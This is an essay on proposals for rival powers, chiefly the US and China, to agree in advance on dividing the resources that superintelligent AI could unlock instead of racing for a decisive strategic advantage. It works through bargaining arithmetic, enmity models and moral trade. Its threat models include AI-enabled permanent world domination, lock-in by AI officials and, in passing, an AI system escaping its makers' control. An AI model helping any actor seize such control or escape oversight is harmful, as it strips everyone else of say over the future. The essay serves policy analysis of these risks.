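# Dividing the Future Among Rival Powers Instead of Winner-Take-All

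## Rival powers, advanced AI and the idea of dividing the future

Dividing the future is a proposal for what rival powers should do if AI becomes capable enough for one of them to dominate all the others. The rivals, in practice the United States and China, would agree in advance how to divide the resources or control that such AI makes possible, and would keep to that division whoever got there first. The idea comes from philosophers and AI forecasters, and it plays no visible part in the talks on AI that the two governments began in 2026. The case for it depends on two claims that sound extravagant at first: that a lead in one technology could decide who controls everything, and that the resources at stake extend far beyond Earth.

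### How a lead could become control

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including designing better AI. No such system exists. Most people who expect one soon think it will come from an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine that surpasses people at designing machines could design a better one, which could then design a better one still.

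In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models grows about two and a half times, so the number of AI workers can grow some 25-fold a year. While AIs do only a small part of the world's research, this growth barely affects the total. Once they do as much as humans, total research effort starts to grow at the AIs' rate, and a century's worth of technological progress might then take less than ten years. This relies on the large assumption that today's trends last until AI matches human researchers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that fields dependent on slow or expensive experiments would speed up less.

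Under such conditions a lead matters more. A six-month advantage in military technology has seldom decided anything between great powers, but if technology moves ten times as fast, six months is equivalent to five years at the old pace. The gap can also widen while both sides grow quickly. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. After ten years, the American economy is about nine times as large.

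A state that gets far enough ahead has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could overpower all its rivals together at little risk to itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. The low-risk condition is hard to meet. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still could not have subdued the Soviet Union without heavy losses. Today a nuclear power that loses a war can still destroy the winner. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have a way to prevent such retaliation, perhaps by locating and disabling the other side's missiles before anyone could fire them, or by breaking into the networks that command them.

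Such control would last, unlike that of past conquerors, who eventually lost what they had won to other states, revolts, succession disputes or their own generals. A winner with superintelligence would face no outside rival, and with machines to do the work and the policing, it would not need its population's cooperation. It could also staff its government with AI officials whose aims never drift. The arrangement would then be locked in, meaning practically impossible to change, and any later settlement of space would happen on the winner's terms.

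Every step here is open to doubt. Rivals may copy a breakthrough within months. Missile submarines may stay hidden even from very clever searchers. A state that sees itself falling behind may attack while it still can. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubted the last step in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) because he thought it would be very hard to keep the goals of complex, learning systems fixed for billions of years. But the case for a division requires only that each government believes there is a serious chance that somebody will reach a decisive strategic advantage, and is unsure that it will be the one.

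### What there is to divide

Most of the future's resources are not on Earth. By Tomasik's figures, humanity used about 10 terawatts of power in the 1970s, while the Sun puts out 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> terawatts, or forty trillion times as much. Nearly all of the Sun's power misses the planets, and machines orbiting the Sun could in principle collect it. One per cent of it would still be 400 billion times what humanity used in the 1970s. The Milky Way also has between 100 and 400 billion other stars.

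The most that rival powers could divide is the reachable universe, the part of space that probes launched from Earth could ever reach. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing sent today, not even light, will ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord put that distance at about 16.5 billion light-years and the number of galaxies within it at about 20 billion, which is two or three for every person now alive.

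The figure is an upper limit that assumes probes leave now at very nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, they would reach at most an eighth of the volume. The figure also depends on the minimum size counted as a galaxy. Nobody knows whether travel between galaxies will ever be practical, so a government could reasonably consider only the Sun and the nearest stars, which would still be a greater prize than any in history.

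The reachable part of the universe shrinks as space expands, but only by about one part in five billion a year, or three or four galaxies. Ten years of negotiation would leave the negotiators about 35 fewer galaxies to divide, out of 20 billion, so any reason to rush rather than bargain would have to come from the rival.

### Winner-take-all and division

In a winner-take-all scenario, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides what happens from then on, while the other keeps only what the winner allows. Each side therefore sees the other's victory as the loss of everything, which makes otherwise reckless acts look sensible, such as skipping safety tests, sabotaging the rival's data centres or starting a war before the gap grows too wide. Some of these acts can leave both states with nothing, by leading to nuclear war or to an AI system escaping its makers' control.

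Under a division, both powers agree on their shares in advance. One may still build superintelligence first, but the other keeps its share, say 40%. Being behind is then no longer a reason to panic and being ahead is worth less, so both have less reason to cut corners. Whether a guaranteed 40% is better than an even chance of the whole depends on how much each side values additional resources once it already has a great many.

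A truce or a pause in AI development can resemble an agreement to divide the future, but neither settles who gets what. A truce stops hostilities, but each side keeps what it holds for the moment and can try for the rest later, so a power that expects to pull ahead has only postponed its bid. A pause changes the speed of the contest without changing the stakes. If Washington and Beijing both stopped training more capable models for five years, they would gain that time for safety work but would still have no agreement on shares. A pause or a joint speed limit can be combined with a division of the future by giving the powers time to negotiate one.

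A merger of states, or a single world project to build AI, gives each partner some say over everything, whereas a division gives each one sole say over a part. Powers that distrust each other have reason to care about the difference, because a junior partner in a merger can be outvoted on every decision but would not need the others' votes to control a separate share.

A victorious state might give its defeated rival a tenth of the galaxies out of decency, and the result could look the same as a division made by treaty. But the rival could not have counted on this gift while deciding whether to race or attack, so the prospect of it does little to reduce the pressure to do either. To reduce that pressure, the states have to agree on a division while the outcome is still open and each side has something to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that agreements to share power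 after very capable AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. Whether the winner would keep its word once it had nothing to fear is a separate problem, and probably the hardest one the proposal faces.

### Where the idea came from

Tomasik's essay is an early, clear statement of this idea. He imagined two ideological camps racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, with the winner imposing its values on all the space it could ever reach, and argued that both would usually do better to compromise. He suggested that the cosmos would be easiest to divide before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes, because factions scattered over millions of light-years could hardly negotiate with or check on one another.

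In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom urged AI projects to commit early to sharing the gains widely, partly because sharing so large a prize would require little sacrifice. Ord's article *Moral Trade* (2015) explains how people who disagree about ethics can make exchanges that each regards as an improvement, as powers with different values would need to do to reach a bargain. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, coined the word "Paretotopian" for an argument he was making by 2019. The word combines "utopian" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, after whom changes that make someone better off and no one worse off are named. Drexler reasoned that when the possible gains are enormous, each party has much more to win from an outcome everyone can accept than from grabbing a larger share at the risk of conflict.

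In a 2025 essay on the intelligence explosion, Forethought listed "races to grab offworld resources" among the challenges that fast progress would bring, along with the danger that the people who control superintelligence could take over. It recommended early work on a legal framework for property claims in space. In *Convergence and Compromise*, from the same year, Moorhouse and MacAskill asked how far groups with different values could each get most of what they want by trading.

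The most detailed version so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes wise choices and China behaves as the forecasters expect. The two countries jointly regulate AI and raise a shared limit on its abilities. According to *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed to the plan, the group moved the question of who gets how many galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that Washington policymakers would find talk of auctioning galaxies too strange.

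That worry seems justified, and it points to a weakness in the whole literature. Bostrom, Ord, Drexler and MacAskill all worked at Oxford, in overlapping circles, and most of the remaining discussion has been among their readers. Few people who have negotiated a treaty have tried to find flaws in the idea.

### What the two governments have agreed

The official talks concern accidents and misuse. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel through which each side could alert the other to serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation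 On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, calls it an AI dialogue. Both texts give its purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House promised that the next exchange would take place by November, while Beijing promised that it would take place in November.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out his aims for the US-China AI talks, which the Straits Times listed in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026): methods for testing advanced models before release, ways to keep human judgment in command of the technology, and the incident alerts. A week later EconoTimes noted, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), that no public statement specified who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

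It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi did meet on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue itself, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place. In December the Free Press Journal, in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not seem to have held a follow-up on AI in Shenzhen, and described the status of both the dialogue and the channel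 as unclear.

None of these announcements mentions dividing the wealth, territory or power that AI might open up, and American officials mostly talk in winner-take-all terms. "But whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters on 20 November, according to the Epoch Times report *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). Bessent said the same day that the United States must stay ahead. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Xi used the Shenzhen meeting to ask for joint work against AI's safety risks, which is also well short of proposing to divide the gains from AI.

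The remarks closest to the idea of a division concern the general balance between the United States and China. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that Washington seeks neither China's "strangulation" nor regime change there. He insisted on "a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific" but left room for some kind of bargain, according to The Korea Times, in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A balance of power leaves each side with something, but only until one side gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is by definition the ability to overturn that balance.

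## Why a guaranteed share can be worth more than a chance at everything

A guaranteed half of the future's resources and a 50% chance of getting all of them give the same amount on average. A government that prefers the guaranteed half must value the first part of those resources more than the last part, or think that fighting over them could destroy them. How much the two sides gain from a deal, if anything, depends on how strongly these reasons apply to both of them.

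### A prize of 10,000 units

Fin Moorhouse works through a simple case in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The United States and China each control 10 arbitrary units of resources today. If they race, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. If they make a deal, each gets 5,000. Both governments believe that without a deal one of them will win, and that each has an even chance.

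Moorhouse assumes that each side has logarithmic values, meaning that every tenfold increase in what it holds is equally good. Going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 1 unit scores 0, 10 units score 1, 100 units score 2 and 10,000 units score 4. Logarithmic values are a strong kind of diminishing values, in which each further unit adds less than the one before.

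The race gives a party an even chance of scoring 4 or 0, for an average of 2. A guaranteed 100 units also scores 2, so the party would find it exactly as good as the race. This amount is the race's guaranteed equivalent, and the deal offers fifty times as much.

A side that values equal proportional changes equally would lose as much by dropping from 100 units to 1 as it would gain by rising from 100 to 10,000, since each is a hundredfold change. It would therefore value a guaranteed 100 units the same as an even chance of 1 or 10,000, even though that gamble pays about 5,000 on average.

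The same steps work for any odds. A side that wins with probability p has an average score of 4p, and the amount with that score is 10<sup>4p</sup>, or 10,000<sup>p</sup>. If the American odds are 0.9, the race is worth 3,981 units to the Americans and about 2.5 to the Chinese. Any split that gives each side more than its guaranteed equivalent is better for both than racing, and all such splits make up the bargaining range. At even odds the range runs from 1% for one side to 99%, and the calculation doesn't single out any split within it.

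The leader prefers an even split as long as 10,000<sup>p</sup> is below 5,000, which holds until p, its chance of winning, reaches about 0.92. The same limit applies to its rival, so both sides will accept half only if each has a chance of winning between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but the split must be uneven. A leader with a 0.95 chance needs at least 6,310 units. One with a 0.99 chance needs at least about 9,120, and its rival would settle for slightly more than the 1 unit that losers get.

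Unless one side is certain to win, there is some split that both sides prefer to the race, although the weaker side might not see it as a good bargain. By this arithmetic, a government with a one in ten chance of winning should accept 3 units, even though it holds 10 today.

The result also depends heavily on what the loser keeps. If the winner reliably left the loser 1,000 units, the race would be worth 3,162 to each side at even odds, and a deal would gain much less. If the loser kept a hundredth of a unit, the race would be worth only 10. If the loser kept nothing, its score would be minus infinity, so a side with strictly logarithmic values would refuse to race at any odds. No government behaves like that. Nuclear powers live with a small chance of total destruction every year and do not give up everything else to remove it. Logarithmic values therefore can't be right for outcomes close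 to zero, and the figure of 100 shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size.

### When twice as much is twice as good

A side has linear values if twice the resources are twice as good to it. At even odds, such a side values the race at 5,000.5 units, the average of the winner's 10,000 and the loser's 1. The deal offers each side 5,000, so two sides with linear values gain nothing from it. Tomasik makes the same point with two imaginary machines, one that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the paperclip machine is twice as likely to win, both are indifferent between racing and a guaranteed split of two thirds for paperclips and one third for staples.

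Tomasik also describes agents that would refuse to compromise, such as someone who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half of all matter would then be worth a quarter as much as one made from all of it. This person would prefer an even chance at all matter, which is worth half as much as getting it for certain. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. The table applies four kinds of values to Moorhouse's prize at even odds.

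| How a side values resources | Guaranteed equivalent of the race | Splits that two such sides both prefer to racing |
|---|---|---|
| By the logarithm | 100 | 1% to 99% |
| By the square root | 2,550 | 25.5% to 74.5% |
| Linearly | 5,000.5 | none |
| By the square | 7,071 | none |

Both sides can still gain a lot from a split if only one of them has linear values. The linear side needs at least 5,000.5 units and a logarithmic rival needs at least 100, which leaves about 4,900 to divide between them. Tomasik notes that insurance works the same way, since the risk matters little to the company and a great deal to the householder, and both benefit from the policy. But a linear side will only accept a split that gives it more than half, so a government that wants a larger share has a reason to claim that its values are linear.

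### The danger of the race and hatred of the rival

So far we have assumed that the race always has a winner, but it could also leave both sides with nothing. Call the probability of this q. If q is 0.1 and the sides are otherwise evenly matched, each has a 45% chance of getting everything. A side with linear values should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 45%. The same is true of its rival, so both sides would gain from any split that gives each of them between 45% and 55%.

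With linear values, the danger of ruin is the only reason to make a deal. The width of the range of acceptable splits equals the chance of ruin, so two governments that put that chance at 1% would have one percentage point to bargain over. The range also narrows if the deal doesn't fully remove the danger. If a 5% chance of ruin remained after signing, it would shrink to between about 47.4% and 52.6%. With logarithmic values, the danger matters much less because the deal is already so attractive without it. A one-in-ten chance of ruin, counted as no worse than losing, lowers the guaranteed amount worth as much as the contest from 100 units to 63.

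A government may care about what its rival would do with the future, as well as about winning, losing and ruin. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper mentions teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but leaves that case out of its analysis.

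Write v for the value of the rival's total victory, so that v is 1 minus the enmity. A side that gets a share s of the future under a deal values the deal at s + (1 − s)v, which is the full value of its own part plus v times the rival's part. It values the race at (1 − q)(p + (1 − p)v). Setting the two equal gives the smallest share it will accept:

s = (1 − q)p − qv/(1 − v)

When both sides have the same v, the bargaining range is q(1 + v)/(1 − v) wide. The table gives the result for even odds and a 10% chance of ruin.

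| Value of the rival's victory (v) | Value of an even split | Value of the race | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 42.5% to 57.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 45% to 55% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 48.3% to 51.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% only |

Hatred shrinks the range because a side loses less from ruin when it detests half of what would be destroyed. At v = 0.2, avoiding a 10% chance of ruin is worth 0.06 to each side, but at v = −0.5 it is worth only 0.025. Hatred also makes each percentage point of territory more valuable, because the side that takes it benefits from it and keeps it from the enemy. A side with v = −0.5 will therefore concede very little in exchange for safety.

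When v is below −1, there is no split that both sides prefer to racing. At v = −1.2, an even split is worth −0.1 to each side and the race is worth −0.09. Both prefer to race because it has a one-in-ten chance of ending in ruin, which is worth 0 to them. Raising q doesn't change this, since a greater chance of ruin makes the race more attractive to both.

That is an extreme attitude, since it means that the rival's victory is worse than ruin by a wider margin than one's own victory is better than ruin. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" means only that v is below zero, so even people who sincerely believed it could have had a small range to bargain in. Most Americans and most Chinese would presumably rather see the other country run the world than have no one left alive. If so, v is positive for both publics, though it could be lower for decision-makers.

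Enmity also affects how dangerous the race is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. If two teams know nothing about their own or each other's ability, and ability and corner-cutting can make an equal difference to who wins, the model's formulas give a disaster half the time at an enmity of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, neither team cuts corners and there is no disaster. A later model, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), also lets enmity between two states affect how much shared risk they accept. So some hostility can give two states more reason to make a deal, because it makes the race riskier, while also making each less willing to concede anything.

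### Why the gain shrinks as the odds become known

In Moorhouse's example, the total gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets a guaranteed share just large enough to compensate it for not racing. At even odds each side needs 100 units, which leaves 9,800. The gain falls to about 6,016 when one side's chance of winning is 0.9, about 3,690 at 0.95, and about 880 at 0.99.

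Each side has a guaranteed share that it values as much as its chance at everything. The gain from dividing the future falls as the odds become more uneven, because this equivalent share rises faster than a side's odds. When the American odds go from 0.5 to 0.9, the American equivalent rises by 3,881 units. The Chinese odds fall by the same amount, but the Chinese equivalent starts at only 100 units, so it can't fall by more than that.

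Moorhouse derives from this a reason to sign a deal early. In one example, the two sides are now equally likely to win, but a test next year will show that one of them has a 90% chance, and nobody can say which. A deal signed today would produce a gain of 9,800 units, while one signed after the test would produce 6,016, whichever side is ahead.

Waiting lowers the expected gain from a deal, even if the odds are already uneven and might become more even. Suppose the American odds are 0.8, where the gain is 8,409, and are equally likely to move to 0.7, where it would be 9,353, or to 0.9, where it would be 6,016. The average of those two gains is 7,685, which is less than the gain available now. Moorhouse proves that this holds from any starting point, assuming that both sides agree about the odds and have already accounted for everything they expect to happen. If both expected the American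 odds to rise, they would already have raised their estimate.

Moorhouse finds that the weaker side loses by waiting, even though its fortunes might improve. If the two sides always share the gain equally, then in the case just described the Americans would get 5,789 units by signing today. Waiting would leave them with either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble worth about 6,091 guaranteed units to a side with logarithmic values. The Americans therefore have a reason to hold out. China would get 4,211 today, while waiting is worth only about 3,759 to it. China can remove the Americans' reason to hold out by offering them 6,150 units now and keeping 3,850, which both sides prefer to waiting.

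Most of this urgency comes from the assumption of diminishing values. With linear values and some danger of ruin, changing the odds shifts the bargaining range but not its width. The leader's share can be 45% to 55% at odds of 0.5, and 72% to 82% at odds of 0.8. Two governments with linear values therefore lose nothing by waiting to learn who is ahead, unless the race does some damage in the meantime. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of waiting, which may be large. In a few years both governments might better understand what they are giving away, and their limited understanding now is one of the main moral objections to binding the future early.

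### Drexler's argument from abundance

Drexler's 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* emphasizes how much bigger the total could become. Two sides start with half a unit each. If the total grows by half, to 1.5 units, a side that takes 90% gets 1.35 and leaves the other with 0.15, less than a third of what it had, so the split is worth fighting over. If the total grows a thousandfold, a side that gets only 10% still has 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

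Taking 90% instead of half then adds little to a side's gains, and Drexler concludes that trying to grab everything has a negative value once the risk of a fight is counted. *Introducing Plan A* relies on the same idea when it describes "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone".

The more the total grows, the smaller the chance of failure that makes a grab a mistake. Suppose a side has logarithmic values and a failed grab leaves it with the half unit it started with. If the total grows by half, an even split raises the side's score by 0.18 and a successful grab raises it by 0.43, so the grab is worth trying unless it has at least a 59% chance of failing. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split raises the score by 3 and a successful grab by 3.26, so an 8% chance of failure is enough to make the grab a mistake.

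It matters that leaders divide the whole expansion at once. If a thousandfold expansion came in steps of 50%, with a new negotiation at every step, each step would look like the small case, and grabbing would be tempting every time. A later article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), states that decision-makers have to see the expansion as a single step. This is another reason to settle shares in advance, but it also makes the argument depend on leaders believing in an expansion they haven't seen.

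On a strict logarithmic scale, moving from half of the total to 90% of it raises the score by the same amount however large the total is. Drexler thinks real preferences flatten out faster than this. Most people who live on $100,000 a year would be much more eager to double it than to receive $200 million a year instead of $100 million, although a logarithm treats the two steps as equal. If he is right, the case for settling is stronger than the arithmetic above implies.

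The argument fails for a side with linear values, which values each additional unit as much as the last. In the same thousandfold expansion, such a side would gain 499.5 units by sharing and 899.5 by a successful grab, so it should try the grab unless the chance of failure is above 44%. Making the total larger still hardly changes that figure. Abundance is a reason to share only for a side that will eventually have enough. A side with linear values never will, so only the risk of ruin gives it a reason to settle.

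### Whether leaders have diminishing values

The assumption is surely right for private consumption. A ruler with 1% of the reachable universe would have about 200 million galaxies, and it's hard to imagine a personal use for the other 99%. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, with perhaps a few spares. A deal that gives her this is nearly as good for her as owning everything, and it may be far more likely than her own victory. A small share would also satisfy people who care mainly about the survival of humanity, or of their own nation and its culture.

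Ideologies are harder to predict. A movement that wants as many happy lives as possible will think twice the galaxies are twice as good, and so may a religious or political movement that wants its truth to prevail everywhere. Moral seriousness can make a party less willing to settle, which is awkward because the proposal's supporters mostly come from moral philosophy. Such movements may still gain by trading resources or practices that they value differently, but a plain division of territory offers them only safety.

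None of these writers has evidence about how an actual president or general secretary values galaxies. Leaders are used to competing over things that don't expand, such as islands, alliances and votes, and they may bring the same habits to a contest for space. Trump's winner-take-all talk about AI fits that way of thinking. But very few governments gamble the state itself on an even chance of doubling its territory, although linear values would sometimes justify the bet. The safest guess is that leaders have diminishing values over wealth and something closer to linear values over power.

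### Relative gains

Everything above assumes that a government cares how much it has. Realist political scientists, who hold that states must look after their own security because no authority stands above them, think states care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with their rivals. A state might turn down a treaty that gave it 5 units because the treaty gave its rival 10, and the rival could later spend the difference on weapons.

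A state that cares only about the gap between itself and its rival values its own victory at 1, its rival's victory at −1, and ruin for both at 0, because ruin leaves no gap. This is the case v = −1, where the bargaining range is a single point. Diminishing returns to resources don't widen that range. If the state wants the largest possible ratio of its own resources to its rival's, winning multiplies the ratio by 10,000, losing divides it by 10,000, and an even split is exactly halfway between on a logarithmic scale. No deal can make both sides better off when one side's gain is by definition the other's loss.

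Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that relative gains are a smaller problem than realists claimed. He found that they do impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less when there are more than two competitors or when the states did not face a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

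The argument continued in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Joseph Grieco, a realist, complained that Snidal had avoided the realist case through his choice of assumptions, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

The dispute hardly matters for a division of the future, because even on Snidal's view, this is the situation where relative gains do the most harm. The main contest has two competitors, and Tomasik describes a race for the first artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once.

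The objection is less damaging if governments care only partly about relative gains. A government that has logarithmic values and subtracts half its rival's score from its own rates an even split at 1.85 and the race at 1, so it still gains a good deal by settling. Two governments with linear values and the same attitude are at v = −0.5 and would have a bargaining range of about three points.

It also matters why governments care how much a rival has. If they fear what a richer rival could do to them, a deal that kept each side safe whatever the other owned would remove that reason. Drexler's 2024 article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, claims that such safety is achievable and that one side's resources need not threaten the other, but it defers the argument. This is a significant omission, because a side with a decisive advantage could take back whatever it had conceded.

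If governments want to be on top for its own sake, abundance helps only a little. In his talk, Drexler imagined a future in which the ranking by wealth stays the same, with billionaires building starships and the poorest people owning only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but it would not satisfy two powers that both want to be first.

### Disagreement about the odds

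Moorhouse's two governments agree on each side's chance of winning. Real governments may disagree, because they hide their best systems from each other and have advisers who flatter them. Tomasik lists such disagreement as one possible reason why animals and states fight when they could split the prize in proportion to their chances, and adds that each side may gain by deceiving the other about its strength.

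How much two governments can disagree about their odds and still reach a deal depends on their values. If both have logarithmic values and each thinks it has a 0.9 chance of winning, at least one is badly wrong, but each would still accept as little as 3,981 guaranteed units to stay out of the race. Together they need less than 8,000 of the 10,000 units, so both would prefer an even split to racing.

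Two governments with linear values have far less room to agree. If there is a 10% chance of ruin and neither government places any value, positive or negative, on the other's victory, a deal is possible only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.11. If each puts its odds at 0.55, they can settle. If each puts them at 0.6, which is an ordinary degree of overconfidence, each demands at least 54%, so no deal is possible.

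In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks that Beijing would accept joint regulation partly because an enforced tie is better than a race it is losing. If Washington estimates the odds the same way, the two governments could agree more easily on a division, but probably not an equal one. An American government that put its chance of winning at 80%, barring ruin, would accept half if it had logarithmic values, but would want at least 72% if it had linear values and thought the chance of ruin was 10%.

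Rival powers can reduce disagreement about their odds by revealing what their systems can do, but this can also make the race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with an enmity of 1 that know nothing about anyone's ability end in disaster half the time. If each team learns both teams' abilities, the chance of disaster rises to two thirds, because a team that sees a close rival behind it cuts more corners to stay ahead. Two governments that compare their systems before agreeing on shares may therefore agree on the odds but race more dangerously, so it would be safer to agree first that nobody will use the comparison to speed up.

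## Moral trade between powers with different values

Two governments with linear values gain nothing from splitting a uniform prize unless they fear ruin. They can still gain if the prize has different parts and they disagree about which parts matter, because each can trade what it values less for what it values more. People exchange ordinary goods for the same reason, since their needs and tastes differ. Moral trade applies this idea to disagreements about right and wrong, such as whether to leave wild nature alone or whether it is acceptable to put machines that can suffer to work.

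### What makes a trade moral

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines the term as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In the main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul enjoys vegetarian food but sees no moral reason to give up meat. Victoria cares about poverty, but not enough to give 1% of her income to fight it. They agree that she will give the 1% if he becomes a vegetarian. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to the poor by changing his diet.

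Direct opponents can still trade if they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would cancel out, so both prefer to send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then values the two opposed gifts as much as a single $500 gift to their own side, so they both prefer the deal if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as it does with their own campaigners. Rival powers that spend heavily to cancel out each other's influence in third countries are in a similar position.

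Ord excludes trades that don't depend on moral disagreement. If two charities swap a car for help with a website, they are trading because they need different things, even if they also disagree about ethics. Pelc (2025) uses a narrower definition in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*. A Jewish and a Christian colleague might swap shifts so that each can observe their own holy days. Pelc calls this ordinary trade, because neither cares whether the other observes anything. In a moral trade, as he defines it, each party cares how the other behaves and would prefer the other to share its views, which would make the trade unnecessary.

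Moral trade also differs from compromise and tolerance. Paul and Victoria could have compromised by having him eat meat half the time, but through trade each gets their way on the issue they care about most. Tolerance means putting up with something one thinks wrong and getting nothing in return, as Victoria did with Paul's meals before the deal.

States already make bargains of this kind. Pelc's examples include a 1987 deal in which the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia protected parts of the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Norway and other rich countries pay into a fund that compensates Brazilian farmers for leaving the rainforest standing. In these deals, however, a rich party pays a poorer one that needs the money, whereas two superpowers would mostly have to exchange concessions.

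### Powers that want different places

Suppose power A puts 9 of its 10 points of concern on Earth and nearby worlds and 1 on distant galaxies, and power B does the reverse. If they split both parts evenly, each gets 4.5 points from the part it prefers and 0.5 from the other, for a total of 5. If A takes Earth and the nearby worlds and B takes the galaxies, each gets 9.

If the two powers raced at even odds and the loser got nothing, the race would also be worth 5 points to each. Specialising is therefore worth 4 points more than racing, even though both powers have linear values and the calculation includes no danger of ruin.

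Both powers can gain from the swap even when the odds are quite uneven. If A has an 80% chance of winning, the race is worth 8 points to A and 2 to B, so both still prefer the 9 points they would each get from the swap. With a 95% chance, A would want at least 9.5 points, which it could get by taking Earth, the nearby worlds and half the galaxies. The other half of the galaxies would be worth 4.5 points to B, compared with 0.5 from racing.

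The gain comes entirely from the difference in priorities. If each power put 6 points on its favourite part and 4 on the other, each would get only 6 by taking its favourite. If both put 9 on Earth, which is probably closer to the actual priorities of Washington and Beijing, they would have nothing to swap. MacAskill gives a similar example in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, where environmentalists keep Earth and utilitarians settle distant galaxies. Such a swap requires someone with real bargaining power to care about distant galaxies, and at present those who do are mostly a small number of philosophers.

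Powers can also gain from compromise when they want opposite things in the same place. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, competing with animal welfarists, who would end that suffering even if most habitats disappeared. Each side has an even chance of total victory, which it values at 100, so fighting is worth 50 to each. Under Tomasik's compromise, the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They also keep some of every species and add lifelike robots. He supposes both sides would value this at about 60.

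That number is made up, but the reasoning applies widely. Unless two sets of values are exact opposites, each side can pursue its goals in the way that interferes least with the other's. Tomasik makes the same point about materials: a side that needs stars to power its computers could give planets to a side that needs iron.

### Paying to stop a hated practice

Suppose the two powers agree that A will hold Earth, the nearby worlds and a tenth of the galaxies, which are worth 9.1 points to A. B will hold the other nine tenths of the galaxies, which are worth 8.1 points to B. B then trains its robots by a method that makes them suffer. The method is slightly cheaper, which is worth 0.2 points to B. A finds it abhorrent, and knowing that it goes on lowers A's total by 3 points.

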